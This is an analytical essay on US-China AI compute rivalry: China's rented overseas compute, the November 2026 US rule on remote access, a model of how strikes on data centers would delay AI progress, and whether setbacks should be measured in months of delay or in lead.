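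Nobody has published a count of how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) notes that if cloud companies track the figure, they do not release it, so the available numbers are model estimates. In October, the Institute for Progress expected remote access to supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with about three quarters of present remote capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Together, the figures imply that China's total compute would grow from about 4.2 million to about 9 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 2.2-fold, in a year.

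ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reaches a similar share by a different method. It estimated in April that renting supplied more than a third of China's compute, and its revised model in November gave about a fifth. However, it estimated that rented chips, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, made up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. Rented chips matter more for training because they are in much larger clusters than China's domestic chips.

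Network delays do not seem to have prevented Chinese developers from using remote chips for large training runs. In an earlier discussion on ChinaTalk, a reader disputed an article's claim that they would, replying that such delays were no real barrier and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably mattered more. Besides the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance, ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

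Estimates of China's share of world compute depend on whether they include rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, including remote access. The Epoch AI estimate that Tao cites is 15%. If China's share were about 14%, between the two estimates, and a quarter of that were rented abroad, about 11% of world compute would be on Chinese soil. That is the more relevant figure for estimating what an attack on China could destroy.

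### The November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricted this kind of renting on 19 November 2026. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that gives companies based in or owned from China access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Providers that already sell more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

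The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the American government may have deliberately left cloud access unregulated so that it could see what Chinese companies were doing and have something to threaten them with later.

Lawyers doubt that the rule is legally sound. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Its support suggests that it thought it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that the rentals were illegal all along, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Enforcement is also uncertain, because BIS will decide applications case by case and has not stated the factors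 it will weigh. The consultancy Rhodium Group expects an outcome between robust enforcement and trading the controls for concessions from China (*Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026).

If BIS enforces the rule, China will suddenly lose compute without any physical damage, and the formulas from the earlier sections apply. If Chinese developers permanently lost the third of their frontier-usable compute that they rent, while total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, they would reach each planned level of compute just over six months late. This matches the six months of lead in the title of ChinaTalk's article. With methods improving threefold a year, the capability delay would start at about two and a half months and grow towards six as developers ran fewer experiments and research slowed. The delay would be shorter if developers replaced the rented chips with domestic or smuggled ones.

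Chinese companies expect some delay. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba was still assessing the effects but warned that the rule could affect its overseas data center plans. Neither company gave a number of months in these early remarks to investors.

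Rented capacity abroad also works as a reserve, because attacks on chips in China do not damage it. Of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents counted above, 1 million are abroad. If an attack destroyed nine tenths of the rest, about 31% of the total would remain, and the logarithmic conversion gives a delay of about seven months at these growth rates. Without the rented chips, under 8% would remain and the delay would be about 16 months. Neither figure allows for replacing the destroyed chips. Renting about a quarter of the compute abroad therefore more than halves the delay, provided the owners keep renting it out.

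### What a crisis would cut off

In a crisis severe enough for one state to attack another's data centers, the target would probably lose access to foreign compute first. The chips in Malaysia or Singapore belong to other companies, and the American government could refuse licences for further hardware or threaten the owners with sanctions. Closing a customer's account takes much less time than rebuilding a data center. If the United States were the attacker, China's remaining compute would quickly fall from the 31% calculated earlier to 8%.

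An American program would be in a better position because American companies already rent most of their compute at home, where foreign export rules do not apply. On the estimates above, the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 12% of that total. A government willing to take capacity from other developers and their customers could therefore replace a leading program's entire stock. However, the replacement chips might not be in clusters large enough for a final training run, and the companies that gave them up would fall behind.

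Access to foreign models would be harder to cut off completely. Anthropic already refuses to sell to China, but the developers it accuses reached Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic now often bans the accounts involved within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK. In a war, companies could serve only customers whose identity they had checked, but they would lose honest customers too. Espionage would depend largely on spies who were already in place.

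A damaged program would still have the answers it had collected, the published models it had downloaded and the weights it had stolen. These fix its capability at the level of the day access ended. They would be most useful in the first months, before undamaged programs had moved ahead, and a prudent government would collect them before a crisis began.

### Copying needs someone ahead

Distillation, published weights and theft all help a program that is behind. Unless it has lost its own weights, a damaged leader gains nothing from them at first, because no other program has a better model to copy.

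Suppose a program with very few chips needs nine months to match another developer's model by copying and downloading. Birch, seven months behind Alder, loses most of its machines and gives up on original research. It now matches each of Alder's models after nine months instead of seven. Its delay is two months no matter how many chips it lost, as long as it kept the few it needs for copying.

If Alder suffers the same damage, it has no one to copy until Birch overtakes it. Birch reaches the next milestone seven months after Alder would have, and Alder needs nine more months to match it, so Alder's delay is 16 months. With a lead of *L* months and a copying time of *c*, the follower's delay is *c* − *L* and the leader's is *c* + *L*, so the leader's is longer by twice the lead. Copying takes longer as the program loses more chips, and some abilities cannot be copied at all. Both delays therefore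 lengthen after heavier damage, but the difference between them remains.

The leader's delay may be even longer, because Birch no longer has a more advanced model to copy. Based on the Institute for Progress figures, if all American developers stopped training on the same day but kept their existing models in service, Chinese developers could keep copying those models and match them after about six and a half months. After that, they would have no better models to copy. If half of the 13-month gap comes from distillation, their later models would arrive up to half a year later than their past progress suggested. If the attack also took the American models out of service, the slowdown would start at once, and matching the last American models could take up to 13 months.

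A trailing state that sabotages the leader therefore slows its own program as well, but only slightly while other leaders remain. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did turn to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences, stopping one company would still leave followers a model to learn from. An attacker that wanted to keep learning from leading models would then have a reason to leave some of the leader's rivals alone.

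## What have models of strikes on AI compute found?

Damage to a whole country's AI industry combines the effects described so far. The country loses chips, deliveries may stop, research slows, and the government decides who gets the remaining compute. Most writers discuss such attacks only qualitatively. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis of how states compete over AI, covers threats to data centers ranging from broken supply chains to local opposition to new sites, but it does not estimate how many months of delay any of them would cause.

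One model gives numerical estimates, and no other appears to be as detailed. It covers the loss of compute in the United States and China, and its author estimates overall that even extensive attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model was published online in 2026 with runnable code and a longer paper whose appendix explains the method and its limits. Oscar Delaney, who doubts that mutual sabotage would work, mentored the author, and Adam Khoja, who defended MAIM with Hendrycks, gave feedback.

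### How the strike model works

The calculation starts from a milestone, an amount of effective compute large enough to train a model of a given capability. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and another is superintelligence.

The next step is to forecast how much compute each country will have. The growth of the world total comes from a published projection by the forecaster Romeo Dean. Each country's share, and how concentrated that share is, come from Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters.

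The author then used the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to represent how methods improve. In that model, compute improves methods by running experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that design them.

Finally, the author removed part of a country's compute, reran the forecast and measured the capability delay, or how much later the country reached the milestone. The runs differed in the share of national compute lost, whether chip production also failed, whether the destruction continued, and whether the government gathered the surviving chips into one project.

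### Lost chips and lost production

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute had very little effect on the date of the milestone. As with a single company, new deliveries soon more than replace the destroyed chips.

In the model, stopping chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as destroying existing chips did, assuming the stoppage removed more than 90% of new compute for years. The effect was large when production stopped early in AI development, but it levelled off at about the time powerful models appeared, because by then the country had already installed most of the chips it needed.

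Combining the two losses did not raise the peak delay by much, but the delay stayed long for attacks at later dates. The longest delays came from continued destruction, in which the country lost 90% of its existing chips, then 90% of its new chips every month, and also suffered damage to chip production.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that compute was due to grow 2.5-fold a year, that methods improve threefold a year regardless, and that the damage permanently holds production at a tenth of its planned level. The table gives the delay in months for milestones that were due at different times after the damage.

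| Loss | Milestone due in 2 months | Due in 1 year | Due in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% of future deliveries | 1.4 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Both, and 90% of the chips that still arrive | 22.2 | 24.9 | 26.4 |

Losing existing chips delays near milestones most, and losing deliveries delays distant ones most. If the country loses both, it always has a tenth of the compute it had planned, so the delay is the same for every milestone. Compared with losing only deliveries, losing both therefore matters most for late attacks, adding a year of delay when the milestone is two months away but only three months when it is two years away.

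The table's numbers do not match the strike model's. The longest delay from lost deliveries is only a little over twice the longest delay from lost chips in the table, but nearly ten times as long in the strike model. The two calculations use different methods and compute forecasts, so only the pattern is comparable.

### When a government pools the surviving chips

All of these results assume that each company keeps its own chips. In further runs, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of everything built afterwards, and the developer uses all of it for research. The model assumes that 37% of that developer's compute went to customers before the attack.

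This almost cancelled the combined loss of chips and production. For example, OpenAI has about 12% of American compute, according to the figures given earlier. If 37% of that serves customers, about 7.6% of the country's compute goes into OpenAI's research. If the country then loses 90% of its chips and the government gives OpenAI 90% of the remainder, OpenAI has 9% of the old national total for research, nearly a fifth more than before the attack. It would have less than before only if the country lost more than about 92% of its chips.

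If the country lost only half its chips, the same policy would give the leading developer about six times its previous research compute. If it lost only deliveries, the developer would have almost 12 times as much on the first day. The author therefore warns that a weak attack could unintentionally give the leading developer more compute. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, might alarm the American government enough to pool the country's chips, which would leave the leading American developer with more compute than if there had been no blockade.

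The calculation overstates the benefit of pooling in some ways. The surviving chips may be too scattered for a large training run. The calculation is also based on the government acting in the same month as the attack, which would be quick for a measure that takes property from some of the country's largest companies. Those companies would also stop contributing their own research.

A more basic problem is that the author compared a damaged country that pools its chips with an undamaged one that does not. But the author argues that the fears that might lead a rival to attack, such as the belief that superintelligence is near, would also lead a government to take control of its AI industry. If the government would have pooled its chips anyway, the right comparison is with an undamaged country that pools them too. The damaged country then has a tenth of the compute it would have had, and at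 the growth rates in the table the delay is again 13.7 months. So the same attack causes either no delay or more than a year's, depending on whether the government would have pooled its chips without it.

The question is most pressing for China, which may pool its computing resources before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the Chinese government will gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can come close to matching American ones. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China is already building a national network to share computing resources across public and private data centers, but that AI chips are allocated to companies inefficiently. The more China pools before an attack, the less it could gain from pooling afterwards, and the longer the same loss would delay it.

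### Whether methods can improve without more chips

The finding that attacks only delay AI depends mostly on the model of software progress. The author argues that once AI systems improve their own methods, efficiency will grow too fast for any loss of chips to hold a country back indefinitely. No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years in any scenario.

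The same loss of chips causes a shorter delay when progress is very fast. If effective compute were growing a thousandfold a year, a country with a tenth of its planned chips would be four months behind, instead of the 13.7 months in the table. But a country that needed the lost chips to start such growth would start later, and it would also lose any AI researchers that ran on them. Damage therefore sets a self-improving AI program back more if it comes before the acceleration than during it.

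Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite in the model described earlier, where methods improve only as experiments allow. Under that assumption, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the delay from a lasting tenfold loss of compute rises from 13.7 months to about 30.

The results under the two assumptions differ most if compute stops growing. Suppose a country's experiments have been growing fivefold a year, and its compute is then cut to a tenth and held there. If research output is proportional to compute, the equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply that its methods would take more than 60 years to become ten times as efficient, enough to make up for the lost chips. Nobody expects a country's compute to stay frozen, but the example shows that when software cannot improve by itself, a delay can be so long that it is hard to tell apart from denial.

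Current evidence, including Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates, does not settle which assumption is right. If the feedback from AI to AI research is still below the threshold for acceleration when an attack happens, as Cunningham and colleagues think it is now, the strike model probably understates the delay from a lasting loss of production. The choice of assumption matters less for a one-time loss of chips, because the country regains most of its planned compute before its methods can fall far behind.

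### Funding and China's share

Losing existing chips causes little delay only if companies keep building at the planned pace. The author expects an attack to discourage private investors and insurers, and says the results apply if a government spends whatever is needed to keep the original schedule. If purchases instead shrank along with the damaged program, the delay would be several times longer, as calculated earlier.

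Investors have begun to consider the danger. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), from the private-market data company PitchBook, concludes that trillions of dollars of planned investment face growing security risks. The author's assumption is weakest from the third year on, when purchases depend on new decisions, and those years matter most in the longer scenarios.

The model also assumes that China's share of world compute will fall from about 14% to 9% by the date of the attack, because the United States will have cut off some of China's legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is a step in that direction. If a quarter of China's compute is rented, as estimated, losing all of it would lower the share from 14% to 10.5%, so reaching 9% would also require some reduction in imports or smuggling.

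This assumption has little direct effect on the estimated delay, since a smaller starting share postpones China's arrival at the milestone by about the same amount with or without an attack. Its indirect effect may be larger, because an attack on Chinese territory would not destroy chips that China rents abroad. If those rentals survive American enforcement, the delay would be shorter than the model implies.

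### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is copying, which shortens the delay for a country that is behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a mutual pause in AI development rather than an attack, includes this effect. In its baseline case, knowledge spreading from the leader to a follower closes 10.6% of the gap between them each month, so about half of any gap would close in six months if the leader stood still. That rate is assumed rather than measured, and was chosen to make the model reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.

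Some evidence from China suggests that the omission matters. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that the American lead in frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. Two or three months is less than the four to six and a half months reported earlier, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans tend to overestimate how fast China is catching up. Even so, any narrowing during a chip shortage is hard to explain with a model in which compute alone determines progress. Possible explanations include copying, Chinese developers' own research, and their use of rented chips.

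The model is a better guide to an attack on the United States than to one on China, because the United States, as the leader, has nobody to copy.

The estimates are probably too short because they leave out the loss of staff. If an attack killed or injured researchers, the program would lose knowledge that no copy of its code contains, and other researchers might leave rather than work at a site that had become a military target. Staff who survive and stay can reduce the loss, as described earlier, but the software model already assumes that research continues.

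Leaving out electricity also tends to shorten the estimated delay, because damage to a power supply can take compute out of use at sites that are otherwise intact. The added delay depends on how long repairs take. A power failure of a few weeks would hardly change the results, but a shortage of replacement equipment could slow every new data center as well as the damaged ones, with the same effect as a loss of chip production.

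The model also uses only national compute totals, so it cannot account for the loss of a particular training run. Alder's next AI model was months late even though its compute recovered within weeks. Estimates based on national totals may therefore understate the delay to the next AI model even when they are accurate for the one after it.

### Other estimates

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rougher rule, that having ten times as much compute gives a lead of about one to two years. By this rule, a country that lost 90% of its chips and never made up the shortfall would be delayed by one to two years, a range that includes the 13.7 months in the table. The rule describes a permanent gap, however, so it overestimates the delay for a country that keeps receiving its planned deliveries. The post also estimates that America has ten times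 as much compute as China. If the rule were exact, China would therefore be at least a year behind, but the estimates above suggest about half that, perhaps because of copying.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The post describes its discussion as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling. The 20 months applies to factories. As with an export ban, compute would be delayed by the full period only if nobody made up for the missing chips. The estimate is much shorter than Epoch AI's lead time for a new plant because firms that already have factories can upgrade them.

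According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, sabotage could disable leading data centers for months. The delay in AI capability would be much shorter than the outage if the country's other sites kept growing.

These figures broadly agree with the strike model but do not independently confirm it. They all depend on similar assumptions about how compute turns into capability, and none comes from a program that lost most of its machines.

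### Delay without denial

The author concludes that attacks on compute can delay a determined country's progress but cannot prevent it. The country can replace destroyed chips, concentrate the surviving ones, and improve its methods so that it needs fewer. An attacker can hinder replacement only by continuing to destroy new capacity, and cannot undo methods that already exist.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only one lets progress continue through the other. It adds that an unexpected improvement in methods could undermine limits on chips with little warning. Likewise, an attack that a government expected to delay progress by three years might delay it by only one.

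Timing makes the threat of a strike harder to use. In the strike model, losing production causes the longest delay when powerful AI is still years away, but at that stage a government has little evidence to justify a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether a state could eliminate a rival's AI program, and argues that war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless is hard to imagine. It suggests that states might accept the risk of nuclear war if the other side's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. In the strike model, most of the compute needed would already be in place by then.

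The author also questions the value of the time gained. A state might want a delay to make AI safer or to negotiate, but an attack would confirm the fears that drove the race. The damaged country would probably move its research into protected sites under military control and prioritise capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Two years gained this way would be worth less for safety than two years gained by agreement. This is a political judgement, and the model provides no evidence for or against it.

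The author suggests that cyberattacks or economic sanctions might deter a government from using AI to automate its own research, even if strikes on compute could not delay it for long. No comparable model estimates how many months of delay either would cause.

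## Should a setback be counted in months or in lead?

The value of a delay to an attacker depends on what the attacker fears. A government that thinks nobody could control a superintelligence wants the first one to arrive as late as possible, whoever builds it, while a government that fears domination by a rival wants that rival to fall further behind. An exchange of attacks can serve one of these aims without the other, so an estimate should give both the absolute delay and the change in the lead.

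### Two countries and one milestone

Suppose country A is due to reach a milestone in month 0 and country B in month 8. The frontier reaches the milestone when the first country does. The table shows how the dates change if the countries attack each other and, in the last row, if both agree to stop work.

| What happens | A arrives | B arrives | Lead | Frontier delayed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 0 | month 8 | A by 8 | 0 months |
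| A delays B by 12 months and B does not answer | month 0 | month 20 | A by 20 | 0 months |
| B retaliates and delays A by 9 months | month 9 | month 20 | A by 11 | 9 months |
| B attacks instead, delays A by 12 months and loses 3 itself | month 12 | month 11 | B by 1 | 11 months |
| Both agree to stop for 9 months | month 9 | month 17 | A by 8 | 9 months |

An unanswered attack by A more than doubles its lead but does not delay the frontier. B's retaliation cancels nine of the twelve months A gained and slows the frontier. If B attacks instead, it ends up ahead even though it loses three months.

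Let *L* be A's original lead, and *d_A* and *d_B* the delays to A and B. The new lead is *L* + *d_B* − *d_A*, and the frontier slips by the smaller of *d_A* and *L* + *d_B*. However badly B damages A's program, the frontier cannot slip by more than A's eight-month lead plus B's own delay, because by then B reaches the milestone. A trailing country that wants a longer delay has to hold back its own program too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own, since sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would invite escalation.

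The same limit applies to a leader that slows down by choice. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. In the table, A can stop alone for up to eight months before B overtakes it. If the follower keeps its pace, the leader alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead.

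### When the date matters more than the winner

A setback should be counted in months of absolute delay if superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI that its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data center. The proposal assumes that states can recognise some level of AI progress and stop it in time to prevent systems smarter than humans. Under that assumption, what matters is when the first country crosses that level, whichever country it is.

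MIRI doubts that sabotage alone could prevent the crossing. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. The essay reports that even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any game observed so far, but notes that the sample is limited. Measured only by the lead, such mutual sabotage might seem to have achieved nothing, although it delayed the frontier.

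MIRI also argues that delay alone is a weak threat. Getting there some months late is unlikely to deter a state that believes superintelligence would bring it world dominance. MIRI would therefore deter states from concentrating large amounts of compute, or from making advanced chips at all, well before anyone approaches the dangerous level. An early limit is easier to monitor, but it also delays some of AI's benefits.

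A fixed threshold can also apply to only one rival. If A is worried that B might gain a particular capability, such as the ability to design a new weapon, A should count B's own delay, which is 12 months in the second and third rows of the table regardless of the damage to A.

Time has little value unless it can be used for something. Delaney compares a joint slowdown with an American race to superintelligence. He breaks the value of each into the probability that researchers solve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and how good the resulting future would be. That future would be shared with China after a slowdown and dominated by the United States after a race. He gives no numbers, but the comparison is easy to work through.

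If a slowdown raises the probability of solving alignment from 50% to 60%, an American planner should prefer it as long as a shared future is worth at least 83% as much as an American-dominated one. If it raises the probability from 10% to 40%, a shared future needs to be worth only 25% as much. People who think alignment is hard will therefore measure a setback in months, while people who think it is fairly easy, or who greatly dislike sharing the future, will measure it in lead. The calculation leaves out the risk of nuclear war, which Delaney treats as a third outcome.

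### When a short lead could be decisive

The lead matters most if a small advantage can grow. Critics point out that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI systems fully automated AI research could leap ahead before its rival reached the same point. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year.

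In the example, suppose the milestone is automated research and it makes progress ten times faster. In the eight months before B gets there, A makes as much progress as would have taken 80 months at the old pace. Both countries then move at the faster speed, and A is still eight months ahead on the calendar, but its models are more than six years ahead measured by the old pace.

Delaney holds that the threat to a country comes from the gap in capabilities, and he does not think arriving a week earlier would bring supremacy. He argues that China would probably keep its position if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. He adds that a large lead may never develop if progress is slow or the follower can keep stealing models during the acceleration.

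His test for whether sabotage has happened is instead a delay of at least six months to American AI development. He puts the chance of this at about 25% by multiplying three probabilities: 70% that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, 60% that it then sabotages American projects effectively, and 60% that the United States backs down.

The two counts can conflict. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and Chinese sabotage delays it by six months, but American retaliation delays China by ten. The sabotage passes the six-month test, yet the gap that made China feel unsafe has grown from seven months to 11. If China instead stole the best American model, the gap would close for a time, but the theft would fail the test because it would not delay American AI. The test is useful for forecasting whether sabotage will slow American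 AI, but China would judge its success by the gap.

### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations had a similar argument about trade and security in the 1980s and 1990s. Joseph Grieco held in 1988 that states refuse agreements that benefit them if a partner would benefit more, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

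where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the difference. A state with a *k* of zero cares only about what it gets itself.

The formula applies to the table if each month of delay counts as a loss of one. When A attacks and B retaliates, A loses nine months and B loses 12, so A's satisfaction is 3*k* − 9. The exchange leaves A better off only if *k* is above 3, meaning A values a month of relative advantage more than three times as much as a month of its own progress. When B attacks and loses three months while A loses 12, B's satisfaction is 9*k* − 3, which is positive for any *k* above a third. Even a mild concern for relative position can therefore make an attack look worthwhile to a trailing state that expects a weak reply.

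Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concerns about relative gains matter most between two states and weaken as the number of states grows. Suppose that a third country, C, is due to reach the milestone in month 12. After A and B have attacked each other, A arrives in month 9, C in month 12 and B in month 20. A's lead over B has grown by three months, to 11, but its lead over C has shrunk by nine months, to three. A leader with several capable rivals therefore has less reason to exchange attacks with one of them.

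Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, attributed states' concern about relative gains to their circumstances instead of their preferences. On his account, states worry when a partner could benefit from using its advantage in war, and much less when war would do too much damage to be worth fighting. For AI, this depends on whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney reports the argument that even an early superintelligence would struggle to do so, since states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome these defences. If they are right, a government has good reason to count the lead. If nuclear deterrence holds, a lead of some months is closer to an ordinary commercial or military advantage.

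### How a lead buys safety

A lead can also make the first superintelligence safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the best-known model of this, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety work slows development, so a developer's score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every developer with nothing.

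Suppose two developers are racing and neither sees any value in the other's success. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses a safety level *s* above *Δ*, the follower can win by skipping safety work. The leader must therefore keep *s* at or below *Δ* to prevent this, so a longer lead allows more safety work and a tie allows none.

Measuring both the leader's lead and its safety work in months makes the result easier to compare with the table. Suppose that making a system fully safe takes 12 months and that half of that work gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. A's original lead of eight months gives it enough time for a 67% chance. If A attacks and B does not respond, this rises to 100%, and if they exchange attacks, it rises to 92%. If B attacks and ends up one month ahead, B has enough time for only an 8% chance.

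The joint stop leaves the chance at 67% because it does not change the lead. The model's assumptions are unfavorable to the joint stop, since safety comes only from giving up speed and researchers learn nothing about safety while development is paused. If researchers learned enough during the nine-month stop to cut the remaining safety work from 12 months to eight, A could complete all of it within its lead. A government worried about accidents therefore has reason to care about both delay, which can shorten the remaining safety work, and the lead, which gives the winner time to do it.

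A weakness of the lead as a goal is that it has no natural stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. The safety model does have a stopping point, the time safety work takes, but nobody knows how long that is.

### Months, capability and compute

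A lead can be measured in calendar time, in the difference between two models' abilities, or in the ratio of two countries' compute. These measures agree only while progress continues at a constant speed.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year. At the earlier speed of about 7.4 points a year, an eight-month lead was worth five points, while a six-month lead is now worth seven. A leader whose margin shrank from eight months to six would therefore be two points further ahead.

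A given compute advantage is worth fewer months when compute grows faster. By the logarithmic conversion, a tenfold advantage is worth about ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but six months if it grows 100-fold.

Even on a single index, months and points can give different measures of the same gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months and by 8 points on average. At 14 points a year, four months would correspond to only 4.7 points. The difference is probably partly because progress comes in jumps. If a closed model's score is already above an open model's when the closed model is released, the points gap is larger than the trend would suggest for that number of months.

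Percentages are the least informative unit. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, 3% of the top score of 166 is five points, or a little over four months of progress, so both publications may be describing a gap of the same size as one that others put at four months. A percentage also depends on where a scale puts its zero.

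The unit should depend on the danger. In a contest between two models, such as one defending computer systems that the other attacks, the capability gap matters. Months measure how long the follower has to wait or the leader has to prepare. The compute ratio measures how many copies of its models each side can run.

### From a compute ratio to a lead

Astral Codex Ten's rule that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years implies that effective compute grows between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year. Recent estimates are nearer 15-fold. The rule fits better if only training compute counts, which has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is worth 17 months.

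The post justifies leaving out methods by arguing that most advances in one country quickly reach the other through publication or theft. It does not specify which compute to count, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, gives the United States about seven times China's compute. 80,000 Hours gives 16 times. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 to 4.8 million, a ratio of about three to one before accounting for the better quality of American chips. Astral Codex Ten also cites the Institute for Progress's projections of how many more chips the United States would add than China in 2026, which range from 31 times as many if smuggling stopped to 1.7 times as many if the United States sold its chips freely to China.

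| American compute as a multiple of China's | What the figure counts | Lead by the logarithmic conversion, in months | Lead by the one-to-two-year rule, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Additions in 2026 with free chip sales | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 5 | 6 to 11 |
| 7 | Total compute, Freedom Frequency | 9 | 10 to 20 |
| 10 | Total compute, Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 12 to 24 |
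| 16 | Total compute, 80,000 Hours | 12 | 14 to 29 |
| 31 | Additions in 2026 without smuggling | 15 | 18 to 36 |

The total stock takes several years to reach the same ratios as the additions. Until then, the existing stock, built up under earlier rules, keeps the difference smaller.

Both conversions imply that small losses hardly change the lead. If damage removed a tenth of American compute, the lead would shrink by about two weeks. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about regulation, estimating that safety rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. By the logarithmic conversion, that amounts to less than three days.

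### Enough compute

CSIS argues that national compute ratios are the wrong measure because a country needs enough compute in one place for one laboratory to train a frontier model, and beyond that point an opponent's larger total matters less. It compares this to nuclear weapons, where a state can deter a rival that has many more warheads. In 2025, CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

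On this argument, damage matters only if it takes a country below the threshold. A loss of 90% would have left China with about 470,000 of its 4.7 million chips and raised the American advantage from three times to thirty. China would still have had enough chips for several clusters of 100,000, if it could bring the surviving chips together. It would therefore have stayed in the race by the threshold measure, even though the loss looks catastrophic when measured by the ratio.

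The cluster needed for a frontier AI model grows every year, so one that was large enough for last year's model is too small for next year's. A small nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack, by contrast, keeps its value when the rival builds more warheads. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if past trends continue, and thinks China's approach of assembling whatever chips it can get will fail at that point. Heavy damage could make it fail years sooner.

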